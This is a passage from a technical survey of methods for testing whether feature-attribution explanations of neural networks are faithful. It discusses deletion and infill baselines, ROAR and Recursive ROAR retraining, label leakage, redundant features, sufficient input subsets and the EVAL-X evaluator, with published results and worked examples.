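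Each test uses one of two replacement functions. Deletion leaves only the kept tokens. Retrieval infill replaces the other tokens with stretches of text from elsewhere in the dataset, after filtering out words that indicate the label.

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient explanations for seven language models on four English datasets. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations had win rates below 50% against random choices, and 14 of these 18 used gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call such explanations "anti-faithful", but most of the 18 are close to chance, and only two are below 40%, the threshold for that label in their own chart. The results are stronger evidence that these explanations often fail to beat random choices than that they often do much worse.

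Changing the replacement function reversed several verdicts. The table gives win rates as percentages. e-SNLI uses the same task as SNLI.

| Model, dataset and explanation | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI, attention | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI, gradients | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1, IMDB reviews, attention | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| Mistral, AG News, attention | 51.7 | 42.7 |
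| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI, attention | 77.3 | 77.5 |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, a tester would slightly prefer attention to gradients when using deletion, but would reject attention and keep gradients when using infill. On the long IMDB reviews, attention had a higher win rate under infill than under deletion for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it severely, while infill preserves its length.

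Reversals as large as Llama 3.2's are rare. Over the 21 combinations of attention explanations and short texts, the median gap in favour of deletion was only 1.7 points. But the largest gap, 44 points, casts doubt on the paper's argument that a matched baseline cancels the effects of out-of-distribution inputs, because the baseline was matched in both tests and the conclusion still changed. A model's reaction to strange text must depend partly on which words remain.

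Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both replacement functions and trusting a result more when the two agree, as they do for Qwen. Infill has its own bias because the borrowed text may contain hints about the label. A replacement that suits one kind of model also may not suit another. For example, BERT's pretraining involved filling in masks, but GPT-2's did not. On SST-2, GPT-2's attention explanations had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion and 12.9% when an "unknown word" token served as the mask.

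With 50 random sets, the test takes about 50 times as much computation as a single score. But the sets depend on the input and the number of tokens, not on the explainer, so a tester comparing several explainers could run them once and reuse the results.

### Removing and retraining

A more thorough remedy is the retraining test of Hooker and colleagues, called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has six steps.

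1. Train a network on the intact images.
2. Use the explainer to score every pixel of every training and test image.
3. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, by the average colour. The shares are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%.
4. Train a new network on the damaged training images, starting from random weights, and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.
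5. Train five such networks for each explainer and each share, because the results of training vary, and average their accuracies.
6. Repeat the procedure with a random ranking and compare.

Lower accuracy after removal indicates a better explainer, because a good one should pick out the pixels that matter. Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 throughout, on ImageNet and on datasets of bird and food photographs. As a second control, they ranked pixels with a Sobel filter, which finds edges in an image without using the network.

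Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that blocks negative signals on their way back through the network) all did worse than random removal on every dataset, whatever share of the input was removed. They also did no better than the edge filter. Without retraining, the same three methods had appeared to work.

SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations of 15 noisy copies of an image, also failed to beat random removal. Two variants did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the 15 explanations before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. In the example image that Hooker and colleagues show, these two methods appear to remove whole objects, while the others remove scattered pixels. Hooker and colleagues do not explain why the two variants work so well.

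ROAR itself used 1,350 of the study's 2,700 training runs, covering 18 ranking methods, five shares of pixels and three datasets. The other half went into the reverse experiment, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest.

Generating the explanations also takes a lot of computation. SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients needs 15 explanations of 25 steps each, or 375 gradient computations per image. For ImageNet's 1.33 million training and test images, that comes to about 500 million gradient computations before retraining begins. ROAR then gives an average for the explainer over the whole dataset, but as Hase and colleagues point out, it can't evaluate the explanation of a single prediction.

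### The retrained network is a different model

ROAR explains one network but measures the accuracy of others. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the result is still meaningful. If accuracy drops, especially by more than under random removal, the missing pixels were very probably informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't drop, the original network may not have used those pixels, or other pixels may contain the same information. Recursive ROAR, a later variant, recomputes the explanation between removals, which is meant to account for this repeated information.

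ROAR can also give a poor score to an explanation that is right about the original model. For example, the classifier for wolves and huskies relies on snow, which is the kind of fault people most want explanations to reveal, and a faithful explanation of its predictions marks the snow. If a tester removes the snow from all the photographs and trains a new network, that network may learn to recognise the animals instead. Its accuracy would stay high, so ROAR would score the faithful explanation poorly.

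Hooker and colleagues' own validation experiment has a similar complication. They generated data with 16 features, where feature j is

xⱼ = aⱼz/10 + dⱼη + εⱼ/10

The label is positive when z is above zero. Only the first four features contain z, because aⱼ is zero for the other 12. All the features share the noise η, in different amounts dⱼ, and each also has a little noise of its own, εⱼ.

They describe the worst possible ranking as one that puts the 12 features without z first. When they removed features in this order without retraining, a linear classifier's accuracy fell quickly, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. They conclude that only ROAR showed the ranking was bad.

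But a linear classifier fitted to such data will generally use the 12 features. Although they carry no information about the label on their own, they reveal the value of η, which the classifier can subtract from the four features that contain z. Its predictions therefore get worse when the 12 features are removed. The test without retraining correctly described this classifier and ROAR correctly described the data, so which result is more useful depends on whether the explanation is supposed to describe the model or the task.

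### Gaps that give away the answer

Retraining also lets the new model learn from where the masks appear, which a fixed model cannot do. Suppose a classifier calls a film review negative if it contains the word "bad" and positive otherwise. A faithful explanation ranks "bad" first wherever it occurs. If a tester masks the top-ranked word in each review, the negative reviews lose "bad" and the positive ones lose some other word. A new classifier trained on these texts can learn that a mask after "the acting was" means a negative review. Its accuracy then stays high, so the faithful explanation gets a poor score.

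This is label leakage, where the pattern of removed features reveals the label. It can happen in images too, since a grey hole in the shape of a 7 still looks like a 7. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, credit Rong and colleagues with identifying in 2022 that mask shapes can leak the label. Rong and colleagues proposed a variant called ROAD, for "remove and debias", which uses different replacement values to reduce such side effects.

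ROAR's design makes some leakage likely. In Song and colleagues' version, the attributions explain whichever class the original network predicts. The removed pixels can therefore carry traces of that prediction, which is usually correct, and the new network can learn to use them during training.

### A preference for blurry explanations

Song and colleagues describe another fault, which concerns how compact the removed area is. They compared removing random single pixels with removing one random rectangle of the same total area. Neither pattern depends on any network. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of retrained networks on a dataset of bird photographs.

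| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| One random rectangle | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

Since lower accuracy counts as better in ROAR, the rectangle would score as an excellent explanation. It probably lowers accuracy so much because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. A new network can learn to cope with scattered holes, but not with one large hole that covers most of a bird.

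Blurring a heatmap makes its high scores cluster, so the removed area becomes more like the rectangle. Song and colleagues applied two standard image filters to the heatmaps of several explainers and control methods: a Gaussian blur, and a filter that gives each pixel the highest score among its immediate neighbours and itself. They made 81 comparisons for each filter, covering three datasets, nine ranking methods and three removal levels. The Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of them, and the other filter improved it in 74. For ROAD, the figures were 78 and 76. Some of the improvements were small, and the results were inconclusive for Grad-CAM, an explainer whose heatmaps are already coarse.

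The filters use only the heatmap, without looking at the network or the image. Song and colleagues therefore invoke the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which in this case is

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

A is the original heatmap, Ã is the blurred one, X is the image, and Z is the network and the explainer together. The quantity I measures how much a heatmap reveals about Z to someone who already has the image. Blurring can't increase I, so a better ROAR score doesn't prove that a heatmap contains more information about the network.

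They add a small counterexample in which the label equals the first of two random bits, x₁ and x₂. One explanation correctly names the bit that a model relies on. If that bit is x₂, a new model can still predict every label from x₁ after x₂ is removed. A second explanation always names x₁, whatever the model does. Removing x₁ destroys all information about the label, so the second explanation scores better even though it reveals nothing about the model.

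The inequality alone does not show that ROAR wrongly ranks blurred heatmaps higher, because processing can make a ranking more accurate without adding information. For example, reversing a ranking that is exactly upside down makes it perfect. Blurring might similarly average out noise in a heatmap. The comparison of random pixels with a random rectangle is stronger evidence, because neither pattern contains any information about a network, yet their scores differ by almost 57 points at the highest removal level.

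This bias may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well in Hooker and colleagues' study, since both seemed to remove whole objects. In Song and colleagues' experiments, before any blurring, smoothness alone accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy across ranking methods, depending on the dataset and removal level. Song and colleagues recommend reporting a heatmap's smoothness alongside its score. All their experiments used images, and they caution that the bias may take a different form in text.

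### Negative scores and cheaper retraining

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, suspect that when ROAR ranks well-founded methods below chance, the fault lies with the test rather than the explainers. They argue that ROAR scores an explainer as if it should find everything in the image that is useful for the task, when it can find only what the network uses. Useful information that the network missed or did not need stays in the image, and the new network learns from it.

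They consider negative attribution scores an especially important source of this leftover information. A feature can get a negative score even if it is typical of the predicted class. Suppose a network distinguishes tigers from zebras, and stripes add 1 to its raw score for "tiger" but 3 to its raw score for "zebra". If the raw scores without stripes are 3 and 0, the probability of "tiger" is 0.95. With stripes they are 4 and 3, and the probability is 0.73. Stripes therefore get a negative attribution for the prediction "tiger", even though they raise its raw score.

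ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so it takes the stripes out of the zebra pictures and leaves them in the tiger pictures. Stripes were ambiguous evidence before the removal, but now they identify tigers with certainty. Cai and colleagues prove that features shared by two classes can become more informative in this way. This is a form of label leakage, though here the remaining features reveal the label, rather than the gaps left by the removed ones.

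Hooker and colleagues' results suggest that ranking features by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, is only a partial remedy. Squaring the scores, which removes the signs, made their three basic explainers only slightly better than random removal.

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features and remove the rest, so that higher accuracy is better. Hooker and colleagues had tried this and found that it hardly distinguished between explainers. Cai and colleagues attribute that finding to mixing signed and unsigned explainers in the comparison. Their own results, in per cent, come from networks retrained after 90% of the pixels were removed.

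| Dataset and test | Random | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, remove the top (lower is better) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST digits, keep the top (higher is better) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, remove the top | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, keep the top | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL-10 photographs, remove the top | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
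| STL-10 photographs, keep the top | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

Integrated gradients ranks last on MNIST when the tester removes the top-ranked pixels and first when the tester keeps them. The 10% of pixels with the lowest scores are enough for 97% accuracy, which is consistent with the explanation that strongly negative pixels are informative.

To save computation, Cai and colleagues replace full retraining with fine-tuning, which continues training the network they are explaining. A version called KAFT ("keep and fine-tune") uses 20% of the training images. A lighter version, KAFT-C, adjusts only the network's final layer, using 10% of the images and ten passes through them. Full training of the three networks in the table took 30 to 300 passes through all the images. They estimate that using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the passes reduces computation by a factor of 100. The tester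 also needs explanations for far fewer training images.

Adjusting only the final layer, as KAFT-C does, keeps the tested network closer to the original, but the frozen layers still process unfamiliar images. On MNIST, with a random 10% of the pixels left, full retraining reaches 78.6% accuracy and KAFT-C only 32.9%. Some of KAFT-C's accuracy loss therefore comes from the unfamiliar inputs, which is the problem retraining was meant to solve.

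A companion test removes pixels in order of the size of their scores and again adjusts only the final layer. On CIFAR-10, none of the three explainers beat random removal in this test when 90% of the pixels were removed. Integrated gradients ranked clearly first in KAFT-C on the same dataset, so the result still depends on whether the tester keeps or removes the important pixels.

Cai and colleagues find that integrated gradients rank first in their tests, as theory led them to expect, and they take this as support for the tests. This is weak evidence, because the tests fill removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients start from, which may favour that method.

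The expected result also failed to appear on SwinT, an image transformer, where integrated gradients did about as badly as random rankings. In this case, Cai and colleagues blame integrated gradients itself, suggesting that the effects of interacting features can cancel along its straight path from baseline to input. For f = (x₁ − x₂)², with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the output is zero along the whole path, so both features get a score of zero even though changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise to the path improved the results on SwinT, which is consistent with this explanation but does not rule out a fault in the test.

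## What happens when several features carry the same information?

Features can be redundant in a model or in a dataset. In model redundancy, a trained model responds to several features, any one of which is enough for its prediction. In dataset redundancy, several features carry the same information about the label, whether or not the model uses them all. For example, if film reviews that contain "superb" nearly always contain "wonderful" too, the two words are redundant in the dataset but not in a classifier that responds only to "superb".

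Redundancy in the model distorts tests that keep the model fixed, because removing one feature has no effect while another can take its place. If a test retrains the model, redundancy in the dataset distorts the result, because the new model can learn from information that the original one did not use.

### When either of two words is enough

Suppose a sentiment classifier outputs 0.50 for an empty text. Adding word a, word b, or both raises the output by 0.40. Adding word c raises it by 0.05 whatever else is present, so the output for the full text is 0.95.

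Under leave-one-out, word a scores 0 because word b keeps the output at 0.95 when a is missing. Word b scores 0 for the same reason. Word c scores 0.05 and ranks first, although it accounts for only a ninth of the total rise.

Shapley values rank the words more sensibly. In half of the possible orders of adding the words, a comes before b and adds 0.40. In the other half, it comes after b and adds nothing, so its average is 0.20. Word b also gets 0.20, and c gets 0.05. But neither a nor b ever changes the output by 0.20, and the scores don't show that either one would have been enough without the other.

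Comprehensiveness and sufficiency give the following results. Swapping a and b changes nothing, so three rankings cover all six.

| Ranking | Prediction after removing 0, 1, 2 and 3 words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.95, 0.95, 0.55, 0.50 | 0.2125 | 0.1375 |
| a, c, b | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| c, a, b | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.50 | 0.1375 | 0.2125 |

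The ranking a, b, c has the best comprehensiveness, because the prediction collapses once both redundant words are removed. The ranking a, c, b has the best sufficiency, because b adds nothing when a is already present, but it also has the worst comprehensiveness. Normalising the scores would not resolve the conflict, since a, c, b would then get the best possible value on one metric and the worst possible on the other.

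*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives two definitions that help explain the conflict. A set of features is sufficient if keeping only that set leaves the prediction within a small margin ε of the original. It is necessary if removing the set brings the prediction within ε of the baseline. With ε = 0.05, word a is sufficient by itself, and so is b, but the smallest necessary set contains both because the words are redundant. A ranking scores well on sufficiency if it starts with a small sufficient set, and on comprehensiveness if it starts with a small necessary set.

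Zhou and Shah note that removing any single word from "This movie is great, superb and beautiful" can't change the decision. They argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency overcome this problem because both metrics also remove several words at once. The example with a, b and c partly supports them. Leave-one-out's ranking, c, a, b, does worse on both metrics than the random average of 0.158, so either metric would show that it is poor. However, the best ranking differs between the two metrics.

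Leave-one-out's scores are correct, since removing *a* alone changes nothing. They mislead only if a reader takes a score of 0 to mean that the model ignores the word. A greedy search for the most comprehensive ranking would go wrong in the same way and rank *c* first.

### Inputs with several sufficient subsets

Instead of forcing redundant features into one ranking, an explainer can list the sets of features that are enough on their own. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, call these sufficient input subsets. They choose a threshold τ that the prediction must reach, and look for a collection of non-overlapping sets with three properties:

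- Each set alone keeps the prediction at τ or above.
- No smaller part of a set does so.
- Masking all the sets together brings the prediction below τ.

Trying every combination of features would take too long, so their procedure masks features one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowers the prediction least, until none remain. It then restores them in reverse order until the prediction reaches τ, and the restored features form one set. The procedure masks this set and repeats the process with the remaining features until they can no longer bring the prediction to τ. The resulting sets meet the second property only approximately. Removing any single feature from a set lowers the prediction below τ, but a much smaller subset might still be enough to reach it.

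With τ = 0.90, the procedure returns {a} and {b} for the three-word example and leaves out c. This shows that either a or b is enough on its own, which the Shapley values did not show. With τ = 0.93, no single word is enough, but {a, c} and {b, c} both are. The procedure then returns only one of these sets, because both contain c and the sets it returns are not allowed to overlap. Which one it returns depends on how it breaks the tie between a and b.

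Overlapping sufficient subsets are easy to find in text. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example in which "Tastes" and "good" form one minimal sufficient subset and "Tastes" and "refreshing" form another. It also warns that some subsets are artefacts of removal. In another example, either of two occurrences of "amazing" is sufficient, but the second plays no part in the model's decision on the full text. This could happen if a model stops at the first strong word and reads further only when that word is missing. Such a model can give the same outputs on every ablated input as one that combines both words, so no removal test on a fixed model can distinguish them.

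Carter and colleagues applied their procedure to a network that predicts ratings from beer reviews. In one review, they found three separate groups of words, each enough for a positive prediction about the aroma. They also took the same number of top-ranked words from LIME and integrated gradients, but these words alone often failed to reach the threshold. The comparison favours their method, which selects words by this criterion, but it shows that top-ranked features are not always sufficient together.

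Finding k subsets among p features takes on the order of p²k forward passes. For a 20-word sentence, the first subset takes about 210 passes. An image with thousands of pixels would take millions, so *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) uses gradients to choose many pixels to mask at each step. Masking m pixels per step takes about p/m gradient computations per subset. The subsets are still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

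Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into 49 patches and looked for sufficient subsets of them. They set the pixels outside a subset to zero and counted the subset as sufficient if it let the classifier, VGGNet, keep at least 90% of its original confidence and no smaller part of the subset did so. For about 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough.

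Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 sufficient groups of patches per image if the groups cannot overlap, and 4.51 if two groups can share one patch. These averages are hard to reconcile with their breakdown, in which 79% of the images have only one non-overlapping group. That would put the first average near 1.2. The search clearly found images with several sufficient groups, but it is uncertain how common such images are. The count also depends on the replacement function, because smaller groups were enough when they blurred the hidden pixels instead of blacking them out.

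A single heatmap can't show whether the classifier needs two bright regions together or would accept either. In *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), Shitole and colleagues tested whether this matters to users. Sixty students saw pairs of partly covered photographs and predicted which one the classifier would be more confident about. Those given Grad-CAM heatmaps got 5.3 out of ten right and those given I-GOS heatmaps got 5.4, hardly better than guessing. Neither kind of heatmap helped significantly compared with no explanation. A third group got 8.6 right using a graph that showed up to three groups of patches, each sufficient for the classification, and the classifier's confidence after further patches were removed.

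Part of this advantage comes from the confidence values, which are close to what the questions asked for. Other students, who saw only the sufficient groups, scored significantly lower than those who saw the full graph.

### A spare copy of the information

Retraining tests such as ROAR face a different problem. A table might have ten columns, of which x₁ and x₂ are identical and predict the label, while the other eight contain only noise. If the original model uses x₁ and ignores x₂, a correct explanation ranks x₁ first and may well rank x₂ last.

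If a tester removes the columns in this order and retrains each time, the new models learn to use x₂, and accuracy stays high until the last removal. A ranking with x₂ first and x₁ last is wrong about the original model, but ROAR can't distinguish it from the faithful ranking, because the two columns hold the same values and both rankings therefore produce the same accuracy curve.

In the ten-column table, both rankings lead to a sharp drop at a late level of removal, the pattern that Hooker and colleagues expected to reveal repeated information. The drop shows that something useful remained until then, but it doesn't show whether the ranking was right about the original model.

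In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) treat a ROAR result as inconclusive unless performance falls significantly below the random baseline, because a retrained model can use redundant words that were not masked. In their example, the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a retrained model can still infer the sentiment from "really liked" after a tester masks "great".

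### Recursive ROAR

Their remedy, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the explanation after every removal. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on the intact texts.
2. Use the explainer to score every token in the training and test texts.
3. Mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores in each text.
4. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance on the masked test texts.
5. Explain the new model's predictions on those masked texts, and mask the next 10% of tokens. Tokens that are already masked stay masked.
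6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until every token is masked.
7. Do the same with randomly chosen tokens, and repeat everything with five random seeds.

Suppose we remove one column at a time from the ten-column table and train a new model after each removal. A faithful explainer would rank x₁ first for the original model. With x₁ removed, the next model would have to use x₂, so the explainer would rank x₂ first. Accuracy would collapse after two removals instead of ten.

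Madsen and colleagues tested the method on the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues had used to validate ROAR. It has 16 features, including four that contain the signal z, which Madsen and colleagues describe as mutually redundant. Hooker and colleagues had compared removal orders fixed in advance, which avoids the problem of redundancy, while Madsen and colleagues used the weights of a linear model as the explanation. With recursion, the accuracy curve was identical to that of the ideal order, which removes the four informative features first, but without recursion it was worse. Since a linear model's weights describe how it uses its features, ROAR without recursion had given a poor score to an essentially correct explanation.

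To summarise a whole curve in one number, they propose the relative area between curves, or RACU. Let rᵢ be the share of tokens masked at step i, pᵢ the performance when the explainer chooses the tokens, and bᵢ the performance when chance does. The performance with everything masked is b_I. Then

RACU = Σᵢ ½(rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ)[(bᵢ − pᵢ) + (bᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)] / Σᵢ ½(rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ)[(bᵢ − b_I) + (bᵢ₊₁ − b_I)]

The numerator is the area between the random curve and the explainer's curve, and the denominator is the area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked. Dividing by this second area matters on datasets such as SNLI, where RoBERTa still scored 71% with one sentence of each pair fully masked, because it could infer much of the answer from the other sentence.

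Suppose performance at 0, 50 and 100% masking is 90, 70 and 50 for random tokens, and 90, 55 and 50 for the explainer. The area between the two curves is 7.5, and the area between the random curve and the fully masked performance of 50 is 20, so RACU is 7.5/20, or 37.5%. A score of 0 means the explainer is no better than random on average, and a negative score means it is worse. The measure is only roughly independent of the step size, although Madsen and colleagues describe it as independent. In this example, an explainer that brought performance down to 50 at the first step would still score only 50%, whereas smaller steps would allow a higher maximum.

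### Results on eight datasets

Madsen and colleagues tested four explainers on eight text datasets with two architectures, a recurrent network with an attention layer (LSTM below) and the transformer RoBERTa. They did not test attention on RoBERTa because its many attention layers provide no single way to score a token. Anemia and Diabetes consist of hospital records, and the three bAbI sets are artificial question-answering tasks. "Input × gradient" multiplies each gradient by the input value. The table gives RACU in per cent.

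| Dataset | LSTM, attention | LSTM, gradients | LSTM, input × gradient | LSTM, integrated gradients | RoBERTa, gradients | RoBERTa, input × gradient | RoBERTa, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
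| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

No explainer scores highest on every dataset and model. Attention has the highest score on five datasets with the LSTM, and plain gradients have the highest on five with RoBERTa, although several of these leads are smaller than the uncertainty across seeds. An explainer's ranking can also reverse when only the architecture changes. On SNLI, integrated gradients do worse than random removal with the LSTM but best of all with RoBERTa. They also take about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that the extra computation is rarely worthwhile.

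Recursion made the clearest difference on Diabetes, whose records average about 2,200 tokens and repeat a lot of information. Plain gradients and input × gradient did not measurably beat random removal on either architecture with ordinary ROAR, but both did with recursion. The same was true of integrated gradients on RoBERTa.

Masking 10% of tokens at a time is a compromise, because a large step can mask irrelevant words before the explainer can find the other copies of the same information. Madsen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with one token per step for the first ten tokens. On bAbI-3, masking the tokens chosen by gradients lowered RoBERTa's performance to 30% after ten single-token steps, compared with 65% after one step of about 30 tokens.

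They report that their general conclusions held after this change, but the order of the explainers sometimes differed. For the LSTM, integrated gradients had the highest RACU on IMDB and the lowest on all three bAbI tasks. With single-token steps, it was the worst on IMDB and among the best on bAbI. The single-token experiment covers only the top-ranked tokens, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Even so, which explainer appears most faithful on a dataset may depend on the step size.

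### What recomputing changes

Recomputing the explanation changes what the test measures. In Recursive ROAR, the original explanation decides only which 10% of the tokens are removed first. Each later round has a new ranking, so the tester never uses the rest of the original one.

The three-word example shows how much this can matter even with a fixed model. Suppose an explainer gives all the shared credit to a, so that the scores for a, b and c are 0.40, 0 and 0.05. Removing the words in order of score (a, c, b) gives a comprehensiveness of 0.125, the lowest possible. If the tester recomputes the scores after removing a, the score for b rises to 0.40. The order becomes a, b, c and the comprehensiveness 0.2125, the highest possible. The original explanation is the same in both cases, and someone who sees only that explanation would still conclude that b doesn't matter.

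Recomputing doesn't help every explainer. Leave-one-out still starts with c, scores both a and b at 0, and ends with the same 0.1375.

After retraining, the later explanations describe models other than the original. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their test evaluates an architecture on a task, not a particular trained model. In the ten-column table, an "explainer" that ignored the model and ranked columns by how well they predict the label could remove x₂ first and x₁ second. Accuracy would collapse after two removals, the best possible result, even though the original model never used x₂. Recursion keeps a redundant copy from lowering a faithful explanation's score, but it can't detect when an explanation names the wrong copy.

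Recursive ROAR is therefore better suited to choosing an explainer for a given type of model and task than to checking a single explanation. Label leakage can still affect it, although a good explainer would rank the leaking words highly in the next round, which would remove some of the leakage.

The recursive version of ROAR needs as many training runs as ROAR with the same steps, about 50 per explainer for each dataset and architecture. A tester can run ROAR's levels of removal in parallel, but each round of the recursive version requires the model from the previous round. The tester must also compute a new explanation for every text in each round. Madsen and colleagues consider the test impractical for SHAP, and difficult for large language models, which are hard to fine-tune repeatedly.

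### Separate scores for unique and redundant contributions

Some recent work gives each feature several scores, so that redundancy becomes part of the explanation. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, measure how much a feature i reduces a fixed model's error when it joins a set C of other features, with typical values standing in for whatever is absent. They call this reduction the gain and derive three scores from it:

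unique = smallest gain over all sets C

redundant = gain when i is alone − smallest gain

synergistic = largest gain − gain when i is alone

A feature is synergistic to the extent that it helps more with other features than alone. The table shows the three scores for the running example, using the rise in the prediction as the gain. The last row uses a modified model whose output rises by 0.40 only when both a and b are present.

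| Feature | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, when either a or b is enough | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| c | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| a, when the model needs both a and b | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The Shapley value of *a* is the same whether the model accepts either word or needs both, although removing one of the two words changes the output only if the model needs both. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) also notes that Shapley values do not separate redundant from synergistic contributions.

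Researchers have also used a signed score for each pair of features, reading a negative value as redundancy and a positive one as synergy. This works for a and b, whose joint effect is 0.40 less than the sum of their separate effects. Aghilar and colleagues prove that it fails when the label depends on whether an odd number of three binary inputs equal 1. Every pair then scores 0 or ±¼, depending on the method, while the researchers' own scores correctly describe each input as purely synergistic. Aghilar and colleagues present this as an exact failure on a minimal example, which need not extend to all data.

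On artificial data with eight features whose roles were known, their estimates of uniqueness correlated at 0.98 with the correct values. They also divided 880 chest X-rays into 196 patches each and removed the top-ranked patches first. The average prediction during removal (lower is better) was 0.269 for their method, 0.294 for integrated gradients and 0.309 for random rankings. This result supports the ranking but doesn't test the split into three scores, because nobody knows the correct split for an X-ray.

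Computing the exact scores, like computing exact Shapley values, requires evaluating every possible set of features. Each set takes several forward passes with different replacement values, so longer inputs require sampling. Sampling can miss the set with the smallest gain, which makes a feature look more unique than it is. In the three-word example, if no sampled set contains b, word a gets a unique score of 0.40 and a redundant score of 0. The method is most likely to overlook redundancy in long inputs, where repeated information is common.

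*A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) proposes a less demanding check: add features in random orders and compare what each member of a pair contributes when it comes first and when it comes second. In the example, whichever of a and b comes first contributes 0.40 and the other contributes nothing. If the model is fixed, a tester who estimates Shapley values from random orders has already run the forward passes this check needs.

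For dataset redundancy, the corresponding scores come from models fitted to different sets of features. Ontivero-Ortega, Fania and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns*, compute unique, redundant and synergistic scores this way for each case. They used linear regression to predict Alzheimer's mortality in 107 Italian provinces over five years from 32 features, such as air pollution, income and deaths from other diseases. Mortality from circulatory disease was the best single predictor, but most of its information was also available from other features. Ozone and nitrogen dioxide had the highest unique scores.

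These results show what information the features contain about mortality in the data, but not which features another trained model uses. A model fitted to all 32 features could rely heavily on circulatory mortality, or it could do almost as well without it.

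## Can a model be trained once so that removal tests need no retraining?

ROAR trains new networks for every explainer because the features it removes depend on the explainer. If a network had already learned to handle missing features anywhere in the input, a tester could use it to score any explanation without further training. Some researchers train a separate network for this, used only as an evaluator. Others train the task model itself to handle missing features.

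### A separate evaluator

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) introduced an evaluator called EVAL-X to expose a fault in one family of explainers. Each of these explainers has two networks. A selector takes the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor outputs a label based on those features alone.

If researchers train the two networks together, the selector can pass the label to the predictor through its choice of features. With handwritten digits, it could select pixel 3 for every image of a 3 and pixel 7 for every image of a 7. The predictor could then identify the digit just from which pixel was selected. Jethani and colleagues prove that one selected feature per input is enough for such a code if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes. L2X, an explainer of this type, reached 96.0% accuracy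 on MNIST digits while selecting one pixel per image.

ROAR would miss the fault, because a new network trained on the same selections could learn the same code. EVAL-X avoids this by training its evaluator q on random selections. The training maximises

E[log q(y | m(x, r))]

where y is the label and m(x, r) is the input with a mask in place of every feature for which rⱼ = 0. Each rⱼ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the input and the label, and E is the average over training examples and random choices of r. The positions of the masks therefore contain no information about the label, so the evaluator can't learn a code from them.

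With D features, there are 2ᴰ equally likely selections, so the objective is an average of 2ᴰ separate objectives, one per selection. Each is highest when q gives the true probability of the label given the selected features. The mask identifies the selection, so a flexible enough network could maximize all these objectives at once. After training, the tester keeps the features that an explanation selects, masks the rest and measures how well the evaluator predicts the label.

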